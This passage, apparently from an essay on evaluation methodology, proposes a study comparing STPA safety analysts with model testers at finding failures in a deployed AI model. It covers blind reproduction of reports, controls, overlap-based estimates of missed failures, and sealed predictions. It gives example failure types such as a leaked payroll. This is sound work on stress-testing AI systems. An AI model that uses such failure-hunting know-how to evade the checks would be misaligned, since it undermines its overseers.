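A separate group would then try to reproduce every reported failure on the assembled assistant, without knowing which team had reported it. Someone would first have to rewrite the reports in a common format, since a mention of the administrator would reveal that a report came from the analysts. The group would run each case several times, along with a control that removes the supposed cause, as ROGUE-AI does. It would discard failures it couldn't confirm, merge duplicates by a rule fixed in advance, and rate how serious the rest were. It should also state how many reported failures it discarded, because a team that submits many guesses creates extra work for others.

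Suppose the group confirms 30 failures from the analysts and 25 from the model testers, and 10 of these are the same.

| Found by | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Both teams | 10 |
| Analysts only | 20 |
| Model testers only | 15 |
| Either team | 45 |

The analysts would have found 20 failures that the model testers missed, but would have missed 15 that the testers found. The teams' totals, 30 for the analysts and 25 for the testers, are close enough that a different pair of teams might reverse their order. Severity could also change the result, for instance if the analysts' 20 were mostly small delays and the testers' 15 included a leaked payroll.

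The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. If the teams had searched independently and every failure had been equally easy to find, the total would be about 30 × 25 ÷ 10, or 75, which leaves 30 that neither team found. The real number would probably differ. The teams use methods that cover different places, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Failures that are obvious to everybody have the opposite effect.

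The study would need several teams of each kind, all working on the same assistant. Even two teams using the same method would find different failures, because people notice different things. If two teams of model testers also had only 10 failures in common, the analysts' 20 extra findings would be weak evidence that their method finds failures that model testing misses.

The comparison would also need teams with full access to the assistant but no special method, because the STPA analysts might find more failures only because they could see the settings and talk to the staff. If ordinary testers with the same access did equally well, the firm should give its testers that access and could save the cost of training them in STPA.

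The organisers could test the claim about listing failures beforehand at little extra cost. They would seal each team's list, let the firm use the assistant for a year, and then have someone outside the study compare the lists with what went wrong, including near misses.
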